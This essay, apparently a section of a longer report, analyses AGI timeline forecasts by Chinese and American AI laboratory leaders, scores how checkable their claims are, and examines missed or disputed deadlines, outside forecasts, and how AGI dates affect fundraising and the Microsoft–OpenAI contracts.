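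If success in research depends on luck, any single date is close to a guess, but researchers can still give odds. Suppose, for illustration, that they have a 2 percent chance each month of finding a method that works, and that AGI follows soon afterwards. The chance that they have found it is then about 38 percent after two years, 70 percent after five and 91 percent after ten, so all three of Liang's numbers from 2024 could come from one consistent view. If two years pass without success, the chance over the next two years is still 38 percent. Liang could have given his investors odds like these, but he would have had to make up the monthly chance, because he had no working method to base it on.

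#### "No critical point"

An investor noted that Liang often describes AGI as arriving gradually, and asked whether this meant the process had no critical point. "It has no critical point, but it is non-linear," Liang answered. He meant that AI can speed up AI research, so progress may accelerate later. He also saw no limit so far to the gains from making language models larger.

Without a critical point, it is less obvious what a date for AGI would refer to, but a forecaster can choose a level of ability, such as matching professionals in 45 of 50 occupations, and predict when AI will reach it. Demographers do the same when they forecast the year in which a country's population will pass 100 million, though nothing special happens at that number. The acceleration is a more serious obstacle, because a small error about when it starts or how strong it is can move the date by years.

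Liang's answer is also hard to square with his view of continual learning. If general intelligence becomes easy once AI can learn continually, then solving continual learning looks very much like a critical point. He may have meant that the solution will come in pieces, as his remark about many technologies suggests. Otherwise the two answers conflict, and an investor could not tell from them whether to expect a breakthrough or gradual progress.

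#### The problems he did date

Liang was willing to put a time on problems he knew how to solve. He expected Chinese developers to have dealt fairly well with their shortage of high-quality training data within a year, or by about mid-2027. They mainly lack examples labelled by skilled people, and he said half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on these. Chinese companies had been doing this work for only about six months, less time than American ones. He said the bottleneck was time and had little to do with money, but he had said earlier that DeepSeek could not afford to label data on the American scale. His forecast may therefore depend on money more than he implied.

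He also said that new industries usually overcome a talent shortage in two or three years, and that the shortage in AI had already eased. He had precedents for that claim, including the early web, when companies could not find enough people to build sites, and a later shortage of pilots. Continual learning has no comparable precedent because nobody has solved it before.

He expects embodied AI, which acts in the physical world through robots, to come after AGI. ChinaTalk reports that he considers world models, which learn to predict how an environment behaves, "irrelevant" to raising the level of intelligence. He thinks AI that can improve itself will work out robotics later. His own sequence is therefore continual learning, then general intelligence, then robots. ChinaTalk also noted that he did not sound like someone racing against time.

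### Wu

Wu set out his view of the future most fully on 24 September 2025, in a keynote at Apsara, Alibaba's annual cloud-computing conference in Hangzhou. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025) has the full text in English. afraw (2025) published a shorter translation in *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* and described the speech as the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence. The speech was also unusual for Wu, who had long been known as reserved and rarely spoke in public.

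Wu defined AGI as a system with general cognitive abilities like those of people, and said that achieving it "now appears inevitable". (In her commentary, afraw translates the phrase as "a certainty".) He treated AGI as almost certain but gave no timeframe, whereas Altman wrote in 2024 that superintelligence was possible within a few thousand days, without saying how likely that was. Nobody could show that Wu was wrong, because AGI might always arrive later.

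He then described three stages on the way to superintelligence:

- In the first, the emergence of intelligence, AI learns from humans. The internet had already put most human knowledge into digital form, and models trained on it learned to hold conversations, answer questions and reason in several steps.
- In the second, autonomous action, AI assists humans. People set the goals, and AI breaks them into smaller tasks, uses software tools and operates some physical devices.
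- In the third, self-iteration, AI surpasses humans. It learns directly from the physical world and improves its own training, until an early form of superintelligence emerges.

Wu placed the present in the second stage. He thought most agents could still handle only short, standardised tasks and would need to write code much better before they could take on long ones. He called better coding a necessary step towards AGI. He did not say how long the second stage would last or what would mark its end.

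Wu's third stage requires raw data and self-learning. His example of the need for raw data was a car company planning next year's model. At present, an AI system has to work from customer surveys, which are other people's summaries of what drivers want. Wu argued that if it had all the underlying data from the vehicles themselves, it could design a far better car than a team of people could by discussion. Self-learning would include recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own training systems, improve the flow of data into them and redesign their own architecture. It would also include continual learning, in which models learn from every interaction.

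#### "Far in the future"

Six weeks later, on 7 November 2025, Wu gave a shorter version of the same scheme at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (Zhang, 2025) gives an edited English transcript. This time Wu described the second stage as the transition towards AGI and said the industry was at its very beginning. He also said superintelligence "remains far in the future", a caution absent from the September text.

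Zhang wrote in the summary that AGI had become "a present reality", which goes well beyond the transcript. Wu had said that the move towards AGI was just starting, but a reader who saw only the summary would conclude that he had declared it achieved.

In Wuzhen, Wu did endorse a government target for 2035. The State Council, China's cabinet, had called in August 2025 for AI to reshape the country's economy and society by that year, and Wu was confident that this was within reach. The goal concerns how widely people and companies use AI, so China could meet it with systems that fall well short of AGI.

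#### Money and electricity

In his Apsara speech, Wu gave years only for inputs, namely investment and energy use. Alibaba was carrying out a three-year plan to invest 380 billion yuan, about $52 billion, in AI infrastructure, and he promised further investment. He also expected the company's data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022, or about 26 percent more each year.

He linked these sums to superintelligence only loosely, saying that investment on this scale would help to "welcome the era of ASI". He did not say that he expected superintelligence in about 2032, and his remark in Wuzhen makes it doubtful that he did, although a listener could easily infer it. He also said that worldwide investment in AI would exceed $4 trillion over five years and would inevitably speed up the development of stronger models, but he did not say by how much.

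In September 2026 Wu told the same conference that Alibaba aimed to have more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. It is unclear whether this target is higher than the previous year's. If both figures measure the same thing, Alibaba had about 2 gigawatts in 2022, and Wu restated the old target in units that outsiders can check. But his 2025 target was for energy use and his 2026 target was for capacity, and he did not give the 2022 figure in either speech.

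#### A thousand times human thinking

Wu seems to have taken his figure of 1,000 times human thinking from the Industrial Revolution rather than from any trend in AI. According to Yicai Global's report of the 2026 speech, he said that machines already do 99.9 percent of physical work and would ultimately do 99.9 percent of cognitive work. At that share, machines do about 1,000 times as much work as humans.

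He put machine thinking today at less than 3 percent, so it would have to grow at least 33,000-fold, or double about 15 times. How long that takes depends on the assumed growth rate, and Wu has given two very different rates in his speeches. In 2025 he said that consumption of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, was doubling every two to three months. If tokens are a fair measure of thinking and that pace continued from September 2026, machines would reach the 1,000-fold level between March 2029 and June 2030.

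But in 2026 he compared AI to electricity. Li (2026), in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*, quoted him as saying that all the electricity the world generated in a year around 1900 would last only two hours today. Generation therefore grew about 4,400-fold in some 126 years, and at that pace 15 doublings would take more than 150 years. Wu did not choose between the two rates, so his listeners could expect the change within four years or not in their lifetimes.

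Li also reported that Wu now saw recursive self-improvement as the specific route to superintelligence. A model would repeatedly find its own weaknesses from real feedback, design experiments, construct data and evaluate the results. Alibaba said that one of its models had already been doing this for more than a month without human involvement. The 2025 scheme placed such work in the third stage. Part of that stage had therefore begun less than a year after Wu called superintelligence far off, and before anyone at Alibaba had said that the second stage was over. If the stages overlap this much, it is hard to judge how much is left from the stage the industry is in.

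Alibaba was much more exact about hardware at the same conference. Besides the chip due in early 2027, it announced two server processors for that year, another for 2029, and new cloud regions in Turkey, Finland and the Netherlands within 12 months. It also planned Qwen models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, as a step towards superintelligence. Li gives no year for those models.

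### Yang

Yang has changed how he answers more than the other two have. His interview with the Chinese technology outlet Overseas Unicorn, dated 21 February 2024, appears in English in ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*. In it he divided AGI technology into three levels. The base is the method every developer shares, training a model to predict the next token and improving it by adding computing power and data. The middle level consists of two unsolved problems. The first is how to represent everything, from a book to a three-dimensional scene, in a single form that a model can handle. The second is how AI can keep improving once human data runs out, which Yang compared to unplugging a data cable while leaving the power cable in. The top level is the abilities users notice, such as planning, following instructions and working with very long documents.

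These levels look like Wu's stages, but they describe which abilities depend on which, and a company can work on all of them at once. Yang gave no year for AGI in this interview, but like Wu, he gave dates for the inputs. He was confident that within a year Moonshot could build a model trained with 10^26 calculations, the upper end of what the best models then used. He also thought 2025 and 2026 might be a milestone, because by then models would do most of their computing on data they had generated themselves.

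He also estimated what AGI would cost. ChinaTalk's translation has "tens of billions of dollars", while another English version has hundreds of billions. The lower figure fits his reasoning better. He said that GPT-4 had cost several tens of millions of dollars to train and that developers needed to scale up by at least 100 to 1,000 times. Starting from $50 million, that gives $5 billion to $50 billion. Estimating a cost implies that AGI is a definite goal, which is not how he would talk about it a year later.

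The interview also contains part of a forecast. Yang believed that every problem in AI is ultimately one of context length, the amount of material a model can take into account at once. He said that a context of a billion tokens would solve today's problems. At the time, models could handle hundreds of thousands of tokens, and he expected the number to grow exponentially, as in Moore's law for computer chips. Going from 200,000 to a billion takes a little over 12 doublings, which would take about six years if the length doubled every six months and about twelve if it doubled every year. Yang gave no doubling time, so his forecast does not include a date. He added that length is of little use unless the model stays accurate over all of it, which would make progress slower or at least harder to measure.

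#### "Some degree of AGI"

Eight days later a Tencent journalist published another long interview, in which Yang came close to dating AGI. He named two milestones: a single architecture for text, images and video, and AI that keeps improving without data from people. These were the two unsolved problems from the earlier interview, and he now expected them to take two to three years, possibly less. When the journalist asked him to imagine the world three years on, he replied that there would be "some degree of AGI" (会有一定程度的AGI) and that AI would be able to do many of the things people were doing at the time of the interview, perhaps better.

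That puts some degree of AGI at the end of February 2027. The journalist had chosen the three years, but Yang accepted them and said "will", without the "may" that Liang attached to his numbers. Yang hedged with "some degree", which is so vague that most people could already claim to see it. The phrase also implies that AGI is a matter of degree, an idea he has kept to since.

In November 2024, at a press event for a new mathematical model, someone asked Yang how far away AGI was. He answered that AI was still at an early stage (初级阶段), that its reasoning was not strong enough, and that it could interact with users and the outside world only in limited ways. He described what was missing instead of estimating a date, much as Liang would do with his investors.

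#### A mountain that may have no top

In 2025, after Moonshot released its Kimi K2 model, Yang went further and questioned the idea of arrival itself. "AGI may be a direction," he said, as quoted in The AI Corner's *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook*, and he rejected the idea that one climbs a step and reaches AGI overnight. The newsletter's quotations seem to come from automatic transcription and translation, since Anthropic's Claude appears in one of them as "Cloud". Their general meaning is clear enough, but the exact wording, including the "may", is less reliable.

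He argued that AI improves unevenly. Models already beat 99 percent of people in mathematics and programming contests, but the world did not change overnight. He expected AI to pass the human level in other abilities one by one. The economic effects would take longer still, as with the steam engine, which engineers developed fairly quickly but which took about a century to reorganise the economy.

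Yang also returned to an image from the Tencent interview, where he had compared his first year at Moonshot to driving towards a range of snow-capped mountains without knowing what was in them. Now he said, "Maybe this snow mountain has no end," and added that he did not know but hoped so. The model's name fits the image, since K2 is a famously hard mountain but lower than Everest. Yang was reading *The Beginning of Infinity*, by the physicist David Deutsch, and took from it the idea that problems are inevitable and can be solved. Each solution reveals new problems, so a company that solves one difficulty in training AI will then face another.

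Uneven progress is a good reason to doubt that AGI will arrive overnight, but AGI could still have a date. Under Hassabis's definition, it arrives when AI gains the last human ability it lacks, even if it masters chess, mathematics and programming years apart. To reject this, Yang would have to argue that the last ability matters little, or that the list of abilities has no end because people will keep adding to it. His remarks about the mountain suggest the second. That is reasonable as a view of science in general but less convincing as a view of human abilities, because their range is large but does not grow every time a machine acquires one.

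In 2026, The AI Corner presented Yang's 2025 answer as something he had "just explained", although Moonshot had by then moved on to Kimi K3. Yang gave at least one prominent talk of his own that year, a keynote on 10 January at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit organised by Tsinghua University and the developer Zhipu, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

### Where the three disagree

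None of the three now gives a year for AGI, and they disagree about the order of events. Liang expects continual learning to come first and to make general intelligence easy to achieve. Wu expects AGI to arrive before models can learn from every interaction and rebuild themselves. Liang will have been wrong about the order if AI matches people at most cognitive work while its weights still stay fixed after training, and Wu will have been wrong if continual learning comes first.

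They also differ on what data AI needs. Wu thinks AI cannot go far beyond people until it has raw data from factories, vehicles and the rest of the physical world, which would suit a company that sells cloud computing to those industries. Liang thinks it already can within a certain range, and gave the example of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that in 2016 played a move no human player had expected. In 2024 Yang hoped to do without new human data. Each view implies a different reason why AGI might be late. For Wu it would be too few sensors and customers, for Liang the lack of a working method of learning, and for Yang in 2024 the lack of a way to make a model improve on its own data.

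They also disagree about whether AGI has a definite point of arrival. In 2025 Wu spoke of crossing a "singularity", after which technology would advance at a speed people cannot imagine. Liang expects progress to accelerate but sees no such threshold, and Yang hopes that progress never ends. If a company released a model in 2028 that kept learning for months on the job, they would probably interpret it differently. Going by their own accounts, Liang would expect general intelligence to follow without much trouble, Wu would say that the third stage was well under way, and Yang would ask what the model still couldn't do.

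## How checkable the claims are, and how the dates have fared

Some of the six leaders' claims have a known date by which they could be proved wrong, but others could never be proved wrong. The table scores one main claim from each leader on the five parts of a checkable prediction. Each part earns one point if the leader supplied it, or half a point if he supplied it only loosely.

| Claim | Event | Definition | Date | Probability | Test | Score |
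| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman, August 2026: by the end of the year OpenAI will have an internal system he would call AGI | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| Amodei, January 2025: AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things, most likely in 2026 or 2027 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | 3 |
| Hassabis, January 2026: a 50 percent chance of AGI within the decade | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | 3½ |
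| Liang, 2026 (leaked transcript): once AI can learn continually, general intelligence becomes easy | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | 1 |
| Wu, September 2025: AGI appears inevitable, and AI will then improve itself until superintelligence emerges | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | 2 |
| Yang, 2025: AGI may be a direction, and nobody reaches it overnight | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |

Altman's claim has a clear deadline and a clear event, since OpenAI either has the system or doesn't. But the standard is his own opinion, he gave no odds, and outsiders can't inspect the system. Amodei loses half a point on the definition because he has set two different standards. In 2024 he described a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, but in 2025 he required only one smarter than almost all humans. He gets half a point for probability because he said only "most likely".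 He never said how anyone would measure "almost all things".

Hassabis is the only one of the six with a number in the probability column, and his definition is the strictest. He loses half a point on the date because "within the decade" could mean 2030 or early 2036, and another half on the event because AGI could "come" to a laboratory years before customers can use it. His Einstein test earns half a point because it would check only one of the many abilities he requires.

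Liang at least predicted an order, which events could contradict. He was fairly clear about what continual learning is, but not about what he meant by general intelligence or "easy". Wu defined AGI and described his stages, but didn't say where one ends and the next begins. His word "inevitable" serves as a rough probability. Wu and Altman have the same total score even though Altman gave a deadline without a definition and Wu did roughly the reverse, so the totals mean little by themselves. Yang's score of zero is hardly a criticism, because he was objecting to the question. His 2024 remark about "some degree of AGI" would have scored for its date but not for its definition.

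Together, the three leaders from American-owned laboratories score 2½ out of 3 for their dates and ½ out of 3 for their tests. When those dates arrive, people will mostly be arguing about what happened. The narrower claims whose dates have already passed have led to the same kind of argument.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He conceded that "we may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. The systems were to run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Altman did not define an intern. Before the deadline, a summary of Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* described the plan as a system that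 could independently handle tasks that take a person a few days.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that "according to our measurements" it had reached the goal. It now defined an intern as a system that does clearly specified research tasks while people direct it, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The new definition kept the length of the tasks but replaced "independently" with "under human direction" and no longer mentioned the chips.

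The most widely repeated figure was 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of research output, but OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, not what they produced. Six hours spent on a dead end add as much to the total as six hours spent on a discovery. If a workday is eight hours, 3.1 agent-workdays are about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock for every researcher at work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* made the related point that the number measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

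OpenAI's other data are closer to the question. Agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and those tasks are much shorter than the few days in the definition. Very little of what agents produced was high-level planning. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's supply of computing had also grown a lot, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone. An AI classifier determined which tasks had succeeded. OpenAI disclosed most of these limits and called its measurements preliminary.

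Gear Live (2026) complained that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. The description is fair, but it doesn't show that the grade is wrong. The September definition is modest, and a system that needs some help on half of its longer jobs could easily satisfy it, since human interns need help too. The intervention rate does count against OpenAI by the earlier standard of independence. So the company probably met its date, but for something less impressive than many people had expected in October 2025. It could have avoided the dispute by publishing the definition then.

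The March 2028 goal has the same problem, but OpenAI still has time to fix it. In the 2025 livestream Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described a tool that could take on larger projects autonomously, from forming hypotheses to writing up results. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the word "true" and wrote of an automated researcher that works "under human supervision". OpenAI could make the goal much easier to check by promising now to republish two of its own figures in 2028: the share of agents' work that goes into high-level planning, and the share of successful tasks that needed a person to step in. Meeting the goal would still not be AGI in Hassabis's sense. According to the summary of Heaven's article, Pachocki does not expect systems as smart as people in all ways by 2028.

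### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei's best-known forecast about programming had two deadlines, both of which have passed. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, he said he thought AI would be writing 90 percent of the code within three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. He said it might be writing essentially all of the code within twelve months. He expected programmers to keep deciding what to build and how to design it.

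He did not say whose code he meant. If he meant all code written worldwide, the share was nowhere near 90 percent when the first deadline passed. In October 2025 he said the forecast was already true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubted that this was true even at Anthropic.

Part of the disagreement was about what to count. Suppose a team adds 10,000 lines to its product in a month and AI wrote 7,000 of them, or 70 percent. Suppose AI also wrote 40,000 lines of scripts that somebody ran once, to draw a chart or clean up a file, and then deleted. Counting those too raises AI's share to 47,000 of 50,000 lines, or 94 percent. The forecast fails on the first count and succeeds on the second. It is also unclear who "wrote" a line that a model drafted and a programmer then corrected.

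In January 2026, two months before the second deadline, an Anthropic spokesperson said AI was writing 70 to 90 percent of the company's code. That was still short of essentially all of it, and Anthropic was about the most favourable place to test the prediction. Amodei was therefore too early about the industry, but within his own company he was off by months at most, a good deal closer than many programmers predicted at the time.

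By late 2026 AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, but that share is a poor measure of how much faster the work goes. If programming takes 40 percent of a researcher's time and AI does nine-tenths of it instantly, the researcher still needs 64 percent of the old hours and so works about 1.6 times as fast. OpenAI made the same point in September when it warned that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

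### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Three days before OpenAI reported on its intern, it released GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He hedged most of his statements. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him more firmly as saying, "I think we're there."

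Journalists differed on what OpenAI was supposed to have achieved. Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026) used the definition in OpenAI's charter, under which AGI outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Forlini remembered the definition as covering all such work. Constantin reported that OpenAI defines AGI as systems generally smarter than humans. A model could plausibly meet one of these definitions and fail another.

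Brockman's case had some support. Astra scored 98.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning in situations new to the model, against 7.8 percent for OpenAI's previous best model and 30 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. It could also operate ordinary software, such as spreadsheets and web forms, often faster than a person. But the charter also requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", and that same week OpenAI reported that its own researchers still had to step in on most of the longer tasks. The data on those tasks end in July, before Astra's release, so they aren't decisive, but they make the declaration look early.

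By September 2026, calling a model AGI also no longer had contractual consequences for OpenAI. It had carried them under the company's earlier agreements with Microsoft, and in October 2025 the two companies had agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration. Brockman called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Siegler called it marketing.

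A company that both defines AGI and judges whether it has arrived can declare almost any deadline met. Suppose a company promises in January to have AGI by December, meaning AI that beats people at "most" kinds of work. In November its best model wins at 60 kinds out of 100. That keeps the promise if "most" means more than half, but not if it means nearly all. Since nobody fixed the number or listed the 100 kinds of work in January, the company can choose both in December, when it already knows which choices make it right. Its executives may sincerely believe the answer they pick.

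Altman's date of the end of 2026 is open to the same move. In August he thought OpenAI was "not quite yet" there, and about a month later OpenAI's president thought it was. Whether Altman agrees by 31 December will be better evidence of how he judges AGI than of what the system can do.

### Thirty-three cycles at Alibaba

A forecast made in stages can also be checked when someone reports that a stage has begun. In Wu's third stage, AI learns directly from the physical world, improves its own training and surpasses people. In September 2026 Alibaba announced that its Qwen3.8-Max model had spent a month improving itself in fully automated runs. The model completed 33 cycles of designing training pipelines, checking data, running experiments and diagnosing errors, according to a company press release in LiveNews.co.nz's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026). The updated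 model's score on an index by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, rose from 40 to 45.

The length of the run is the best evidence for Wu. Li reported that the system worked for a month with "zero participation" from people, which would require it to notice and recover from its own mistakes. Earlier agents were bad at this. The model also did useful work outside its own training. It adapted the software that runs a new Qwen model to a chip that was new to it and raised output by 96 percent. In another experiment, it worked on a chip component's design for more than 60 hours and reduced the component's area by 42 percent.

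The five-point gain is weaker evidence than it looks. Li credits the new score to a combination of self-improvement, post-training (the later phase of training, which shapes a model's behaviour and skills) and other techniques, and Alibaba has not said how many of the points came from the automated cycles. Li also writes of 33 *effective* cycles, so others may have achieved nothing. There was also no comparison with what a team of Alibaba's engineers could have done in a month with the same chips, which might have been a smaller or larger gain.

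A single before-and-after score also doesn't show whether the process speeds up, which is what matters most for Wu's account. If the first eleven cycles added 3 points, the next eleven 1.5 and the last eleven 0.5, the model would have ended at 45 and be running out of improvements. If the gains came in the reverse order, it would also have ended at 45, but each cycle would be making the next one more productive. Alibaba could show which happened by publishing the score after every cycle.

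The experiment therefore shows that part of the third stage is possible, not that the stage has begun. It used no raw data from cars or factories, which Wu had described as necessary, and the model improved its own post-training but did not redesign its own architecture. Wu's claim would be strongly supported if a model built its successor, the successor ran the next round better than the first model had, and this happened several times with the number of chips held constant. Evidence against it would be gains that shrank each time, or engineers with the same budget who kept doing better than the self-improvement loop.

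Wu never said what marks the start of his third stage, so at any point he could say that it had begun or that it hadn't. By a loose standard, American companies are in it too. Fried reported that OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising Astra's training, though the company still says it does not know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Altman's forecast can at least miss its deadline, while Wu can keep saying that his third stage is just beginning.

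### What outsiders expect

Forecasters outside the companies have less to gain from a particular answer, and the better ones publish their definitions and odds. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later, which many readers missed. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checked the scenario's figures for 2025 and found that progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised this to about 75 percent. None of the six leaders seems to have graded his own predictions in this way.

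In November the group moved sharply in the other direction. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use two definitions:

- A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks.

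Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors all now expect the first milestone to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They put the chance of the second arriving before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo expected the first milestone sooner than any of his co-authors did, but gave it only even odds of arriving before 2029.

The biggest reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI (80 percent of a doubling, in multiplicative terms, is 2^0.8, or about 1.74). Even in the most aggressive version of their model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 percent chance. Rerunning the model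 with only the cases that matched METR's number gave a median of February 2027 for the first milestone, while simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028.

I would not treat 2027 as settled on this evidence, because METR said it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3.

A value of 1.3 would be a modest change from the past, while 3 would be an enormous one. The authors also published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

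The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records (superforecasters), gets very different answers. In April and May 2026, it asked when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens within the century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

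Definitions explain little of this gap. The AI Futures Project's second milestone sets a higher bar, comparing AI with the top experts rather than the best tenth of professionals, but its date is some twenty years earlier. The word "every" makes the institute's question harder, however, because a single occupation where AI lags could delay the date for years. Timing also matters, because the panel answered before Astra and before METR's estimate.

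The institute's panel was already much more cautious than the companies in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that most of the panel's forecasts fell well short of the laboratory leaders' warnings that superintelligence was imminent. But the experts also disagreed a lot with each other, which the panel's medians don't show. Differences between the experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

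Hassabis's October estimate of late 2028 to late 2029 now falls between the two groups, much nearer to the AI Futures Project. On automated research, the outsiders now have an earlier date than OpenAI. They expect AI to beat the world's best researchers in 2027, while OpenAI is aiming for a supervised automated researcher by March 2028.

The early forecasts all assume that nobody slows down significantly, but a partial slowdown may not change them much. In August OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons, and the computing it devoted to models of that class fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the decline.

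## What dates do in fundraising

Investors in an AI company are paying partly for profits that would come only after AGI, and money that arrives later is worth less today. An earlier date therefore makes the company worth more to investors who believe it. This gives leaders who need outside money a possible reason to name early dates, though they may not act on it.

### What an early date is worth

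Under the standard calculation, the prize is worth pV/(1+r)^T today, where V is its value when it arrives, p is the probability that the company wins it, T is the number of years until it arrives, and r is the yearly return that the investor demands.

Suppose AGI would be worth $5 trillion to the company that builds it, and an investor who wants a 15 percent annual return gives one company a 20 percent chance of building it. Her claim on the $5 trillion is worth about $658 billion today if AGI arrives in three years, and about $247 billion if it arrives in ten. The inputs are invented, but the ratio between the two amounts, 1.15^7 or about 2.7, depends only on the discount rate and the seven years between the dates. To raise the price as much without changing the date, the founder would have to convince her that the company's chance was 53 percent.

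The effect is larger once the cost of getting there is included. Let the company need $50 billion a year from investors until AGI arrives, whether or not it wins. Three years of that costs about $114 billion in today's money, which leaves the venture worth roughly $540 billion. Ten years costs about $251 billion, slightly more than the prize is worth, so an investor who believes in the later date should not fund the company at all. (In practice she could stop paying after a few bad years, which makes the ten-year case less hopeless than this.)

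A company that needs little money can raise it even with a distant date for AGI. With the same odds and prize, AGI in 20 years is worth about $61 billion today, far more than DeepMind had to raise when Hassabis was describing a 20-year mission to its first investors. The date also matters less if the company already has a profitable business. If a company would be worth $500 billion without AGI, moving the date from ten years to three raises its total value by about 55 percent, although the value of the prize alone rises by 166 percent. Dates should therefore matter most to a company that spends heavily and has little else to sell, and much less to Alphabet or Alibaba.

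But a near date can also be proved wrong sooner, and can then become a handicap. Suppose the founder who said three years has nothing to show by then and says he needs three more. If the investor now halves his chance of success to 10 percent, his prize is worth $329 billion to her. A rival who said ten years from the start has seven left, and if she still gives him a 20 percent chance, his prize is worth $376 billion to her.

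How much this restrains anyone depends on when the company needs its money. A founder who raises ten years' worth of funding before his date passes has little to fear from missing it. Investors also have to agree that he missed, and most of these leaders define AGI loosely enough to dispute it. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code by September 2025 was early for the industry as a whole. Fourteen months later Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering on record, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News. This shows that a company can miss a date of this kind and still raise money, but not that investors ignore missed dates, because Anthropic's revenue had grown enormously in between.

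### AGI in OpenAI's contracts

OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft made AGI a financial risk for the investor, because Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording from July 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner.

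An early date made this licence less valuable. Suppose it earned Microsoft $10 billion a year until AGI. At a 15 percent discount rate, it would be worth about $23 billion if AGI came in three years and $50 billion if it came in ten. Microsoft also had a financial interest in OpenAI's profits, which an early date could make more valuable. Still, the licence gave OpenAI's largest investor a reason to want a later date, which weakens the claim that Altman chose his dates purely to please investors.

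The clause required a definition that a court could apply, and a court would struggle to apply "outperform humans at most economically valuable work." In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had settled on a financial definition in an undisclosed 2023 agreement. AGI would exist only once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. That threshold is a number, but whether a system could reach it depends as much on the market as on the system's abilities. If three competitors sold equally capable systems at cost, OpenAI's might never be able to earn $100 billion, however intelligent it was, while a fairly ordinary system with no competitors might.

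Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until an expert panel confirmed AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. As late as 27 February 2026, the two companies said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed.

Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI removed most of the terms that depended on AGI. Under the amended agreement, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030. These payments are subject to a total cap and are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took those words to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Verge reached the same conclusion. OpenAI (2026) gave "greater predictability" as one of the benefits. The two companies had better access to the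 technology than almost anyone and had tried for years to make payments depend on AGI, but in the end they preferred fixed calendar years.

#### Amazon's $35 billion

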